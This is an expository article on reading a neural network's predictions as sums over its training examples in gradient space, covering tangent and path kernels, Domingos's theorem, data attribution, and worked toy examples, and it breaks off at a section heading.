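# Reading a neural network's predictions as weighted sums of its training examples in gradient space

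## Gradients, training and prediction by comparison with stored examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and returns an output, such as a price, a score for "cat", or a probability for the next word. Training starts from some initial weights and changes them a little at a time, so that the outputs on a collection of training examples become less wrong. The standard training procedure, gradient descent, changes the weights only by adding vectors computed from training examples. One can therefore write the trained network's output on a new input, the query, as the output of the initial model (the network before training) plus a sum of terms, one for each training example. In this form, the network resembles a much older kind of model, which stores its training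 examples and compares every new input with them.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

Let w be the list of all the weights and f(x; w) the output on input x, which we assume for now is a single number. A training example pairs an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, the answer the network should give. A loss function ℓ turns the gap between output and label into a penalty. For numerical outputs, a common choice is half the squared difference, ½(f − y)². The training loss L(w) is the sum of the penalties over all the examples.

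The gradient of the loss, ∇L(w), is the vector of its derivatives with respect to the weights, one entry per weight. It points in the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent steps the opposite way:

wₛ₊₁ = wₛ − ε ∇L(wₛ)

Here s is the step number and the learning rate ε is a small positive number. Since L is a sum over examples, its gradient is too, so each step adds one vector per example to the weights.

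That is full-batch gradient descent, where each step uses the whole training set. Large networks are almost never trained this way, because each step would require a pass over all the data. In mini-batch (or stochastic) gradient descent, each step uses a small random subset, and an example contributes to the update only at steps that include it. The weights are still the starting values plus a sum of example gradients. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, count the terms in this sum as the batch size times the number of steps, so even a modest run of 10,000 steps with 100 examples each has a million terms.

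### Output gradient and loss gradient

Two different gradients go by the same name in much of the literature. The output gradient, ∇f(x; w), holds the derivatives of the network's output on one input with respect to all the weights. It needs no label. The loss gradient holds the derivatives of the loss on one training example, and it does need a label. The chain rule connects them:

∇ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ) = ℓ′ᵢ · ∇f(xᵢ; w)

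The factor ℓ′ᵢ is the loss derivative, the rate at which the loss on that example changes as the output changes. Because it is a single number, the gradient of the loss lies along the same line as the gradient of the output. The loss derivative determines their relative length and whether they point in the same or opposite directions. When the loss is half the squared difference between the output f and the target y, the loss derivative is the error, f − y.

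For example, let f(x) = v(ux + c) be a toy network whose weights v, u and c are currently 2, 1 and 0. Its output on x = 1 is 2. The derivatives with respect to v, u and c are ux + c, vx and v, so the output gradient at x = 1 is (1, 2, 2). If the label is 3, the loss derivative is 2 − 3 = −1 and the loss gradient is (−1, −2, −2). If the label were 2, the output gradient would be the same, but the loss gradient would be zero and the example would not change the weights at that step.

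Forgetting the factor can cause large errors with classifiers and language models. Their usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. If the output is the log-odds of that answer, log(p/(1 − p)), the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is −(1 − p), which has size 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how this affects the search for source documents. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents taught which fact, and ranked the documents by the inner product of their loss gradients with the query's. In a setting with 50 documents per fact and an equal number of distractor documents phrased like the query, the ranking recovered 1% of the right documents. Dropping the factor 1 − p raised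 that to 35%, and also scoring each document only by its ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%. The original ranking probably did badly because they computed the gradients after training, when the network already assigned high probability to what it had learned, so the examples that had taught it a fact had almost no loss gradient left.

In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) prefer output gradients for a related reason. When labels are noisy, the errors left at the end of training are mostly noise, and so are the signs of the loss gradients.

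### Inner product, cosine and the tangent kernel

The inner product compares two gradients by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. It is positive when the gradients point broadly the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point broadly opposite ways. The cosine divides the inner product by the product of their lengths, giving a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on direction.

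In the toy network, the output gradient at x = 2 is (2, 4, 2). Its inner product with the gradient at x = 1 is 2 + 8 + 4 = 14, and the cosine is 0.95. The gradient at x = −1 is (−1, −2, 2), and its inner product with the gradient at x = 1 is −1, with a cosine of about −0.11. One training step on the example x = 1, with label 3 and a learning rate of 0.01, changes the weights to 2.01, 1.02 and 0.02. The output at x = 2 rises from 4 to 4.1406, and the output at x = −1 falls from −2 to −2.01. Both changes match the learning rate times the inner product almost exactly, since 0.01 × 14 = 0.14 and 0.01 × (−1) = −0.01.

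The same holds for any network and a small enough step. A step on example xᵢ changes the output on a query x by approximately

−ε · ℓ′ᵢ · ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(xᵢ; w)

and the last part, the inner product of the two output gradients, is the tangent kernel, K(x, xᵢ; w). It measures how far the network's answers on two inputs are tied together at the current weights. Charpiat and colleagues take this as their definition of similarity from the network's own standpoint: two inputs are alike if one cannot change the output on one without changing it on the other. A network with d outputs, such as one score per class, has a d × d table of these numbers for each pair of inputs, and it is common to pick out one output of interest and work with that.

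These comparisons take place in gradient space, which has one dimension per weight. Each input's gradient gives its position in that space, and inputs that look quite different can be close together.

The choice between the inner product and the cosine depends on the purpose. The cosine has done better at picking out an example to show a user. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) checked how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the class the network had predicted for the query. Using loss gradients, the cosine scored 0.996 on average and the inner product 0.701. With the inner product, a few examples with very long gradients can crowd the top of every list. Ignoring length can also cause problems. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) scaled all gradients to the same length and found fragments such as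 a bare place name and date among the top examples for factual queries. They attributed this to the scaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. A sum that accounts for an output needs the inner product, because a long gradient moves the output further.

The tangent kernel also depends on the weights, so it changes during training. The single step above raises the toy network's kernel between x = 1 and x = 2 from 14 to about 14.26. Over a full training run, the change can be large.

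### Predicting from stored examples

The simplest way to predict from stored examples is the nearest-neighbour method, which keeps every training example, finds the one closest to the query, and returns its label. Closeness is often measured by the straight-line distance between the two inputs, treated as lists of numbers. A common variant takes the k closest examples and averages their labels or returns the most common one. The method needs almost no training, and its predictions depend heavily on the choice of distance.

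A kernel machine uses all its stored examples at once. It computes

prediction = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where the kernel K is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, the coefficients aᵢ come from training and b is a constant. (Some versions pass the result through a further function, for instance to turn it into a class.) Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the kernel is 1/(1 + (x − x′)²), b is 1 and the machine has stored three examples. For the query x = 4:

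| Stored input | Label | Coefficient | Similarity to the query | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | −1.6 | −3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The terms add up to 0.8, and adding b gives a prediction of 1.8. The nearest-neighbour method would have returned 3.5, the label of the example at 3. The kernel machine's prediction is between the labels on either side because the example at 6 has a negative coefficient, which lowers the sum. An example can therefore matter because its term offsets the others, which a list of nearest neighbours cannot show.

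### Three questions about a prediction

People who ask for "the training examples behind this output" may want any of three things, and it is easy to mistake a method that provides one for a method that provides another.

Finding the training examples that resemble a query takes only a measure of similarity, and the result may have nothing to do with how the network produced its output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a language model that retrieves training passages whose internal representations are close to that of its output, and they state that they claim similarity, not causation. An example can closely resemble the query but have had almost no effect on training, because the network already got it right and the example's loss derivative was near zero.

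Someone may instead want to know which examples moved the output during one particular training run. Each step that used an example shifted the query's output up or down, and the example's contribution is the total of those shifts.

Finally, they may want to know which examples would change the output if removed. This effect is called influence, and it depends on a hypothetical training run in which the example is missing and everything else can adjust. The kernel machine above shows how influence differs from contribution. The example at 6 contributes −0.6, so deleting its term would raise the prediction from 1.8 to 2.4. But if we remove the example and recompute the other two coefficients so that the machine still fits their labels (keeping b at 1), the prediction rises only to 2.25, because the new coefficients offset part of the increase.

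The gap can be much wider when the training set contains near-copies. Fifty documents that state the same fact may each have pushed the output towards it, yet removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. It also finds that researchers define influence in several ways, some of them unrelated to each other. Measuring the effect of removing an example directly means retraining the network once for each example left out. This is infeasible for a large model, so most work relies on estimates such as influence functions, which approximate the effect from gradients at the final weights.

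Experiments confirm that the answers differ. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compared methods for image generators, and every method returned skateboarding scenes for a generated picture of skateboarding. That included general-purpose image encoders, which rank by visual similarity alone and use no information about the generator. But the encoders did relatively poorly on a test that removed the selected images and measured the effect. Sindlinger and colleagues took a small language model trained on Wikipedia and looked at the ten training sentences with the highest estimated influence on each of a set of facts. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both of the things the fact connects, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. These are estimates of influence, not results of retraining, and sentences with one of the two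 names are far more common to begin with. A plain text search may work better for finding sentences that state a fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), BM25, a classical formula for matching words, beat the best gradient-based method at this task for a model with 8 billion weights. The same study found that the influential examples and the examples stating the fact overlapped more as models improved.

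### From the perceptron to Domingos

The idea of rewriting a trained model as a sum over its examples is about as old as trainable networks. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, is a single layer that computes the inner product of its weights with the input and answers "plus one" or "minus one" according to the sign. In the textbook version its weights start at zero. Whenever it misclassifies a training example, the learning rule adds that example's input to the weights, multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. At the end the weights are a sum of training inputs, each counted as often as the perceptron got it wrong, and the prediction is the sign of

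Σᵢ (mistakes on i) · yᵢ · (xᵢ · x)

This is the dual form of the perceptron, a kernel machine whose kernel is the inner product of the raw inputs. It goes back to Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr's *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition* (1964). They proved that the perceptron was one case of a wider method that builds its decision from similarity functions, so their convergence theorems for the method also covered the perceptron.

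A deep network's outputs are not linear in its weights, so the perceptron's algebra does not carry over directly to the whole network. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) filled this gap by showing that a network's output under gradient descent evolves at every moment according to the tangent kernel. In a network of finite size, this kernel is random at the start and varies during training. The paper proved that as the layers grow infinitely wide, the kernel settles to a fixed function and stays constant throughout training. Training such a network therefore amounts to training a kernel machine whose kernel is known in advance.

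Two years later, in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) dropped the requirement of infinite width. He let the kernel change and summed it over the whole course of training, calling the result the path kernel. His theorem covers any differentiable model in the limit of infinitely small steps, and he presented it as a generalisation of the 1964 result. He also concluded, more broadly, that deep networks in effect memorise their training data and match queries against it, and that this casts doubt on the common view that they discover new representations. In the slides of his talk *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, he put it more bluntly: "They're just kernel machines with a particular kernel." Irie and colleagues kept closer to Aizerman. They applied the dual form separately to each linear layer inside a deep network, where it holds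 exactly, and remarked that none of the mathematics was new.

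## Weights and predictions as sums over training examples

Writing out n steps of full-batch gradient descent one after another gives the trained weights as a sum:

wₙ = w₀ − ε Σₛ Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(s) · ∇f(xᵢ; wₛ)

where s runs over the steps and ℓ′ᵢ(s) is the loss derivative of example i at step s. Each term is the learning rate times one loss gradient, split into its loss derivative and its output gradient. The equation is exact for steps of any size, because it only adds up the updates.

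The gradients change as the weights do, so an example adds a different vector to the weights each time training uses it. In the earlier toy network f(x) = v(ux + c), v, u and c start at 2, 1 and 0, and the learning rate is 0.01. The first step on the example x = 1, with label 3, adds (0.01, 0.02, 0.02) to the weights. By the second step the output has risen from 2 to about 2.09, the error is smaller, and the same example adds about (0.0095, 0.0183, 0.0183).

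Domingos describes the weights of a deep network as "a superposition of the training examples in gradient space". In physics, superposition means that overlapping waves add up to a single disturbance. Similarly, each example's gradient can have an entry for every weight, and the gradients of all the examples add to the same weights. A network with a million weights therefore stores a million numbers whether it trained on a thousand examples or a billion. Domingos considers this a large practical advantage over ordinary kernel machines, which have to store their training examples.

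For a single linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, the sum for the weights turns directly into a sum for the output. Irie and colleagues write the layer's output on a query as

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ (xₜ · x) eₜ

Here xₜ is the input that reached the layer the t-th time a training example was used, and eₜ is the error signal, which is minus the learning rate times the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Each past input adds its error signal in proportion to its inner product with the query. Inside a deep network, xₜ comes from the earlier layers as they were at that point in training, so the formula compares the trained network's activations on the query with activations from many earlier versions of the network.

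### What the total leaves out

Irie and colleagues remark that nothing is forgotten in this form, since it keeps the whole training history as a list of inputs and error signals. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) repeats the point and adds that access to the stored information may be temporarily lost. This is true of the list, but a network in ordinary use keeps only the total, which Irie and colleagues call a lossy compression of the training experience. Anyone with the list can compute the total, but many different lists have the same total. If one example raises a weight by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the weight ends up the same as if neither example had existed.

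Even a single term does not always identify its example. In the model f(x) = wx, with w = 0 and half the squared error as the loss, an example with input 1 and label 2 and an example with input 2 and label 1 both have a loss gradient of −2. A step on either leads to the same weight. Researchers who study "unlearning", the removal of an example's effect from a trained model, call the deliberate use of such coincidences "forging". *The Measure of Deception* (2025) describes how someone could replace every batch that contains a certain example with a batch that does not, choosing the replacements so that their gradients match those of the originals and the weights follow the same path. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that if two datasets can each reproduce the other's updates exactly, training on either can reach the same set of models.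 In that case, no one could tell which dataset had produced the weights, even from a complete record of them at every step.

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) shows how to construct such alternative training sets for a related sum, which holds for certain classifiers after long training and gives each example one gradient, taken at the final weights. For networks with two layers of weights and ReLU activation (which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero), the paper proves that merging two examples into a single point between them leaves the total unchanged, provided that both have the same label and switch on the same neurons. Splitting an example into two points on opposite sides of it also preserves the total under the same conditions. This works because the gradient changes linearly with the input as long as the same neurons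 are on, so a weighted average of two gradients is the gradient at the same weighted average of the inputs. If the training inputs do not span the whole input space, some of the alternative training sets lie arbitrarily far from the real one.

An attacker with more prior knowledge can reconstruct training data better. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) search for inputs whose gradients, suitably weighted, add up to the difference between the trained and initial weights. They proved that, with high probability, this approximately recovers every training input if the network's first layer is random and fixed and its second layer is wide enough. The proof assumes that training has converged, that the search finds the best solution, that the inputs are some distance apart and that they all lie on a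 sphere of known radius. The sphere is the sort of prior knowledge that Refael and colleagues left out. It prevents the search from simply merging two inputs into a point between them, because that point would lie inside the sphere. Width matters because every weight supplies one equation that the reconstructed data must satisfy, so a wide network trained on a small dataset has far more equations than unknowns.

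Researchers have recovered individual training texts from language models by having the models generate them, a method that doesn't use the gradient sum. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead used the change in a model's weights to look for substitutes for the original texts. In one experiment, they compared a small language model, GPT-2 medium, before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 news items. They treated the difference in weights as the direction of a total gradient and looked for Wikipedia passages whose gradients added up to a vector in that direction. They chose the passages one at a time, because finding the best subset would have meant trying every subset. A model trained on the 1,000 chosen passages, with labels supplied by the fine-tuned model, sorted news into four categories with 80% accuracy, compared with 66%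 for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the benchmark model. The difference in weights was therefore a fair guide to what the data had taught the model. It revealed little about the text itself, since the chosen passages were barely closer in vocabulary to the real training data than the random ones were (85% overlap against 82%).

The sum for the weights is therefore mainly useful to someone who has the training data and wants to know how each example contributed.

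### Domingos's theorem

The output of a whole network is nonlinear in its weights, so substituting the weight sum into the network does not split the output into one term per example. Domingos instead follows the output through training and adds up its changes.

Let the steps become smaller and their number larger, so that the weights trace a smooth path w(t). A step with learning rate ε counts as ε units of training time, so 10,000 steps at 0.001 last 10 units. In this limit, called gradient flow, the weights move according to

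dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Now fix a query x. By the chain rule, its output changes at the rate

df(x; w)/dt = ∇f(x; w) · dw/dt = −∇f(x; w) · ∇L(w)

The training loss is a sum over examples, so its gradient is the sum of their loss gradients, ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; w). Substituting this gives

df(x; w)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) · ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(xᵢ; w) = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) K(x, xᵢ; w)

where K is the tangent kernel at the current weights. Integrating from the start of training to its end at time T gives

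f(x; w(T)) = f(x; w(0)) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) K(x, xᵢ; w(t)) dt

One rearrangement of this equation gives the theorem. The derivation assumes only gradient flow and a differentiable network and loss. The equation holds at any moment in training, even if training stops early or the labels are wrong. With steps of ordinary size it becomes an approximation, but *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) makes it exact again by also tracking the output along the straight line between successive sets of weights.

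The first term of the result, f(x; w(0)), is the initial model's prediction for the query x. It depends on x, so it is not a constant like the b of an ordinary kernel machine.

The tangent kernel supplies the similarity. Its total along the path is the path kernel:

P(x, xᵢ) = ∫₀ᵀ K(x, xᵢ; w(t)) dt

Two inputs have a large path kernel if their output gradients were long and pointed the same way for much of training. Because the path kernel is a sum of inner products, it is symmetric in its two inputs and is a mathematically valid kernel.

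The loss derivative ℓ′ᵢ(t) measures how strongly example i influenced the weights at time t. It multiplies the similarity between example i and the query at time t, so an example that the network fitted early adds almost nothing to the sum later, however similar to the query it becomes.

Domingos uses a sine wave to show that distant inputs can be close in gradient space, since its maxima can be any distance apart on the axis. Suppose a model computes f(x) = a sin(bx + c), where a, b and c are its weights. The derivatives with respect to these weights are sin(bx + c), ax cos(bx + c) and a cos(bx + c). At a maximum the sine is 1 and the cosine is 0, so every maximum has the same gradient, (1, 0, 0), and training on one peak raises all of them equally. The gradients match because the model's formula already contains a sine. If b starts at the wrong value, the model's peaks do not line up with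 the true peaks until training has corrected it, and the path kernel includes that early period. A network that builds the same curve from other functions may have different gradients at different peaks.

### The sign of a contribution

Example i contributes −∫ ℓ′ᵢ K dt to the prediction on the query. At any moment, the sign of its contribution depends on both the loss derivative ℓ′ᵢ and the tangent kernel K.

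In regression with half the squared error, −ℓ′ᵢ is the label minus the output, yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w). Suppose a network that predicts house prices gives 450,000 for a house that sold for 500,000. This example raises the prediction for its own house and for any house whose gradient has a positive inner product with its own, and lowers the prediction for any house where the inner product is negative. If the network later overshoots and gives 520,000 for the first house, these effects reverse. An expensive house can therefore lower the estimate for a similar house, and its contribution over the whole run may be small because large movements in opposite directions mostly cancel. The example always pushes its own output towards its label, because the inner product of a gradient with itself is never negative.

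Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, interpret the regression case as a sum of training errors, each weighted by its example's similarity to the query along the training path. They also show that a changing learning rate only adds a factor inside the integral, so periods with a high learning rate count for more.

Suppose a classifier separates cats from other animals, and its output f is the log-odds of "cat", with p the corresponding probability. With cross-entropy loss, the loss derivative is −(1 − p) for a picture labelled "cat" and p for any other picture. Cat pictures therefore always raise the log-odds for queries with which they have a positive tangent kernel, and other pictures always lower them. This effect weakens as the network becomes confident. Unlike in regression, the loss derivative never changes sign, so a picture's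 contribution to a query can change direction during training only if the tangent kernel between them changes sign.

If one takes the probability itself as the output, as Domingos does, both the loss derivative and the output gradient change. The loss derivative for a cat picture becomes −1/p, which is close to −1 even when the network is almost certain. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, and multiplying this by −1/p brings back the factor −(1 − p). The loss gradient is therefore the same for either output, and so is the path of the weights. Because the split between the similarity and the loss derivative depends on the choice of output, comparing either factor between two analyses that made different choices means little.

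With more than two classes, a training example affects every score. If a network gives a cat picture the probabilities 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the loss derivatives for the three scores are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training on the picture therefore raises its own cat score and lowers its dog and fox scores. Each of the three derivatives has its own tangent kernel with the query score being explained, and the picture's contribution to that score is the sum of the three resulting terms.

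### Coefficients that depend on the query

The sum above does not yet look like a kernel machine, because the loss derivative and the similarity are together inside the integral. To separate them, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel:

∫ ℓ′ᵢ K dt = (∫ ℓ′ᵢ K dt / ∫ K dt) · ∫ K dt

The last factor is the path kernel P(x, xᵢ). The fraction is an average of the loss derivative over training, in which each moment counts in proportion to the similarity between the example and the query at that moment. Writing aᵢ for minus this average and b for the initial model's output gives the theorem as Domingos states it:

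f(x; w(T)) = Σᵢ aᵢ P(x, xᵢ) + b

This looks like a kernel machine, but the coefficient aᵢ depends on the query x. Each aᵢ averages loss derivatives over training, weighted by the similarity between the query and example i at each moment. A different query has different similarities, so the same loss derivatives have a different average. Domingos notes in a remark after the proof that the coefficients and b both depend on x, unlike in typical kernel machines.

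A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose training lasts two units of time, and the loss derivative of one example is −2 during the first unit and −0.5 during the second. Three queries have different tangent kernels with it:

| Query | Tangent kernel, first unit | Tangent kernel, second unit | Path kernel | Contribution | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
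| B | 3 | −2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0 | 3 | none |

For query A, the coefficient is an ordinary average of 2 and 0.5. For query B, it is 5, although the loss derivative never exceeded 2 in size, because an average whose weights have mixed signs can fall outside the range of the numbers it averages. For query C, the positive and negative similarities cancel, so the path kernel is zero and the coefficient, which divides by it, is undefined. The example still raised C's output by 3, so an example can affect a prediction even when its path kernel is zero.

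If the tangent kernel instead stays constant throughout training, it cancels out of the fraction, leaving the unweighted time average of the loss derivative, which is the same for every query. The kernel is constant in linear models and in the infinitely wide networks studied by Jacot and colleagues.

One can also leave out the division, which does not change the prediction. Domingos notes that the proof works equally well with a loss-weighted path kernel, ∫ ℓ′ᵢ K dt, and a coefficient of −1 for every example. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) recommend stopping before the division because they find the coefficients' dependence on the query hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues state the theorem without the division. The loss-weighted form is always defined and gives the exact contribution of each example. It is no longer symmetric, because it uses the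 training example's label and error but needs no label for the query. This asymmetry does not matter when explaining a single prediction, since the query and the training examples already have different roles.

Courtois and colleagues also point out that the equation for df/dt is exactly a kernel machine at each moment, with coefficients −ℓ′ᵢ(t) that are the same for all queries. The coefficients become dependent on the query when one tries to combine the whole series of these machines, each with its own kernel and coefficients, into a single one.

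### Mini-batches, regularisation and linear models

The derivation assumed that each step uses all the training data. For mini-batches, Domingos multiplies each example's term by a factor that is 1 when the example is in the current batch and 0 otherwise. The path kernel and the average loss derivative then depend on the random choice of batches. Two copies of the same document can contribute different amounts if one appeared early in training, when the errors were large, and the other appeared late.

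Regularisation adds a penalty R(w) to the loss that depends on the weights and on no particular example. It adds one more term to the prediction:

−∫ ∇f(x; w) · ∇R(w) dt

Domingos includes this term in b. For weight decay, the most common penalty, R is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, and its gradient is λw. In a linear model without a constant, the term becomes −λ ∫ f(x; w(t)) dt, which steadily pulls the output towards zero. With weight decay, b is therefore the initial model's output plus a correction. This correction is not attributed to any training example, although its size depends on the weights learned from the examples.

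In a linear model, f(x) = w · x, the gradient of the output with respect to w is the input x. The tangent kernel is therefore the inner product of the two inputs and stays constant during training, so the path kernel is that inner product times the length of training. Domingos uses this case to connect his theorem with the perceptron. Courtois and colleagues show that the sum is also exact for finite training steps in this case.

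Linear models also show something less convenient about contributions. Take one weight, starting at 0, and two examples: input 1 with label 3, and input 2 with label 2. No single weight fits both, and with squared error the best compromise is w = 1.4. Under gradient flow, the output for the query x = 1 breaks down as follows:

| Training time | Contribution of the first example | Contribution of the second example | Output |
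|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 | −0.49 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 16.28 | −14.88 | 1.40 |

The output hardly moves after time 1, but the contributions keep growing. At the compromise neither error is zero, so the two examples keep producing equal and opposite updates, which cancel in the output but add to the size of each example's contribution. The size of a contribution can therefore depend on how long training continued after the model stopped changing. If a model fits all its labels, the errors shrink towards zero and this growth slows or stops. If it cannot, because the labels are noisy or the model is too small, large contributions of opposite sign may reflect an unresolved conflict in the data more than how the prediction came about.

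### What the initial model absorbs

For a network that starts from random weights, the initial model's output is arbitrary and often small, but it can still determine the result for unusual queries. Irie and colleagues note that if the input to a linear layer is perpendicular to every training input, the layer returns W₀x, the same output as before training. Similarly, a whole network trained by gradient flow gives the same answer as before training if the query's output gradient is perpendicular to those of all the training examples throughout training, because every example's contribution is then zero.

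In fine-tuning, this term is the output of a pretrained network, so it includes what the network learned from perhaps trillions of words. Suppose a pretrained language model gives the correct name of a country's capital log-odds of 4, and fine-tuning on a few thousand polite question-and-answer pairs raises this to 5. The sum over the fine-tuning examples accounts only for the increase of 1. It leaves out the text from which the model learned the capital's name, so even the largest contributions in the sum are not the source of the answer.

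The pretrained network also affects the terms in the sum. Every inner product uses gradients at weights set largely by pretraining, so pretraining determines which fine-tuning examples count as similar to a query. The same fine-tuning data would contribute differently if fine-tuning started from another pretrained network, even one that gave the same answer to the query before fine-tuning.

In principle, the sum can start from the random initial weights instead of the pretrained ones. The fine-tuned weights are then the initial weights plus the sum from pretraining plus the sum from fine-tuning, and the output splits up in the same way. But this requires the pretraining data and the weights along the whole path, and developers seldom release either. Even for fine-tuning, outsiders usually have only the weights from before and after. *WARP* (2026), a method for inferring the mixture of data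 a model was fine-tuned on, uses artificial checkpoints in place of the missing ones. The simplest of these lie on the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. Morris and colleagues used the same technique. The real path need not be straight, so gradients at these points are guesses at the ones added up during training.

### Another meaning of superposition

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, "superposition" usually refers instead to a network representing more features than it has dimensions, as in *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a curve or the colour red, which the network represents as a direction in activation space, where each neuron in a layer is one dimension. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the basic reason why features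 must then share neurons, which is that there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were often present together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Directions that are not perpendicular interfere with one another, so one active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. The interference does little harm if few features are active at once, and a later nonlinear step can filter out much of it.

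In Domingos's sense of superposition, gradients of training examples add up in the weights over the course of training. In the sense of Elhage and colleagues, feature directions add up in the activations each time the network processes an input. Any network trained by plain gradient descent has the first kind, including one that gives every feature its own neuron. Whether a network has the second kind is an empirical question. It is often possible to work out which features are active, because only a few are active for any one input. The gradients are harder to separate, because the weights contain those of all the training examples at once.

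The two meanings come closest in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023). They trained a similar toy network, with 10,000 features and two hidden dimensions, on training sets of different sizes. With few examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the activations for the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network was treating each data point as a feature. With many examples, it represented five of the real features as a pentagon and largely ignored the others. An independent replication found the same regimes, although the change to real features came at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. These polygons are patterns in activation space, and the one made of data points disappears as the dataset grows. Training still builds the weights from a sum over example gradients, whether the network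 ends up storing its data points or the features they have in common.

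## Making the sum exact for real training runs

Domingos's sum over training examples is exact only when the training steps are infinitely small. In real training, steps are finite, and the query's output gradient changes as the weights move during each step. The update, however, uses training gradients from the start of the step. A sum that ignores the change in the query's gradient doesn't fully account for the output.

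### A two-step example

Let f(x) = u(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂), with weights that start at u = 1, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0. The two training examples are A, with input (1, 0) and label 2, and B, with input (0, 1) and label 1. The loss is half the squared error, summed over both examples, and training takes two full-batch steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The query is (1, 1).

The gradient of the output with respect to (u, v₁, v₂) is (v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, ux₁, ux₂). At the start, this is (1, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1) for B. Both outputs are 1 too low, so the first step adds 0.1 times each gradient to the weights, which raises every weight by 0.1. At the second step, the errors are −0.79 for A and −0.89 for B, so A adds (0.0869, 0.0869, 0) to the weights and B adds (0.0089, 0, 0.0979).

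| | u | v₁ | v₂ | Output on A | Output on B | Output on the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one step | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 1.32 |
| After two steps | 1.1958 | 1.1869 | 0.1979 | 1.419 | 0.237 | 1.656 |

The query's output rises by 0.656. How much of the rise a sum accounts for depends on where it takes the gradients:

| Method | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Total |
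|---|---|---|---|
| Starting kernel frozen | 0.360 | 0.190 | 0.550 |
| One query gradient per step | 0.400 | 0.218 | 0.618 |
| Query gradient averaged along each step | 0.427 | 0.229 | 0.656 |

Freezing the kernel means treating the network as a kernel machine whose similarities never change. The tangent kernel at the start is 2 between the query and A, and 1 between the query and B. In this simplified model the errors after one step are −0.8 and −0.9, so A contributes 0.1 × 2 × (1 + 0.8) and B contributes 0.1 × 1 × (1 + 0.9). The total, 0.55, falls short mainly because the real kernel grows, reaching 2.53 between the query and A by the second step.

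The next method recomputes all the gradients at the start of each step and uses the real errors. At the second step, the query's gradient is (1.2, 1.1, 1.1). Its inner product with the weight change from A is 0.200, and its inner product with the weight change from B is 0.118. These values, together with 0.2 and 0.1 from the first step, give the contributions in the table.

The remaining gap of 0.038 arises because the output is a product. In the first step, u rises by 0.1 and v₁ + v₂ rises by 0.2, which adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 that the gradient at the start of the step does not predict. The second step adds another 0.018 in the same way.

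Averaging the query's gradient along each step makes the sum exact. This model's gradient changes linearly with the weights, so its average over a step is halfway between its values at the two ends. That average is (1.1, 1.05, 1.05) for the first step and about (1.292, 1.148, 1.148) for the second. Over the two steps, A contributes 0.215 + 0.212 and B contributes 0.105 + 0.124, which together account for the whole change in the prediction.

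### How the error shrinks with the step size

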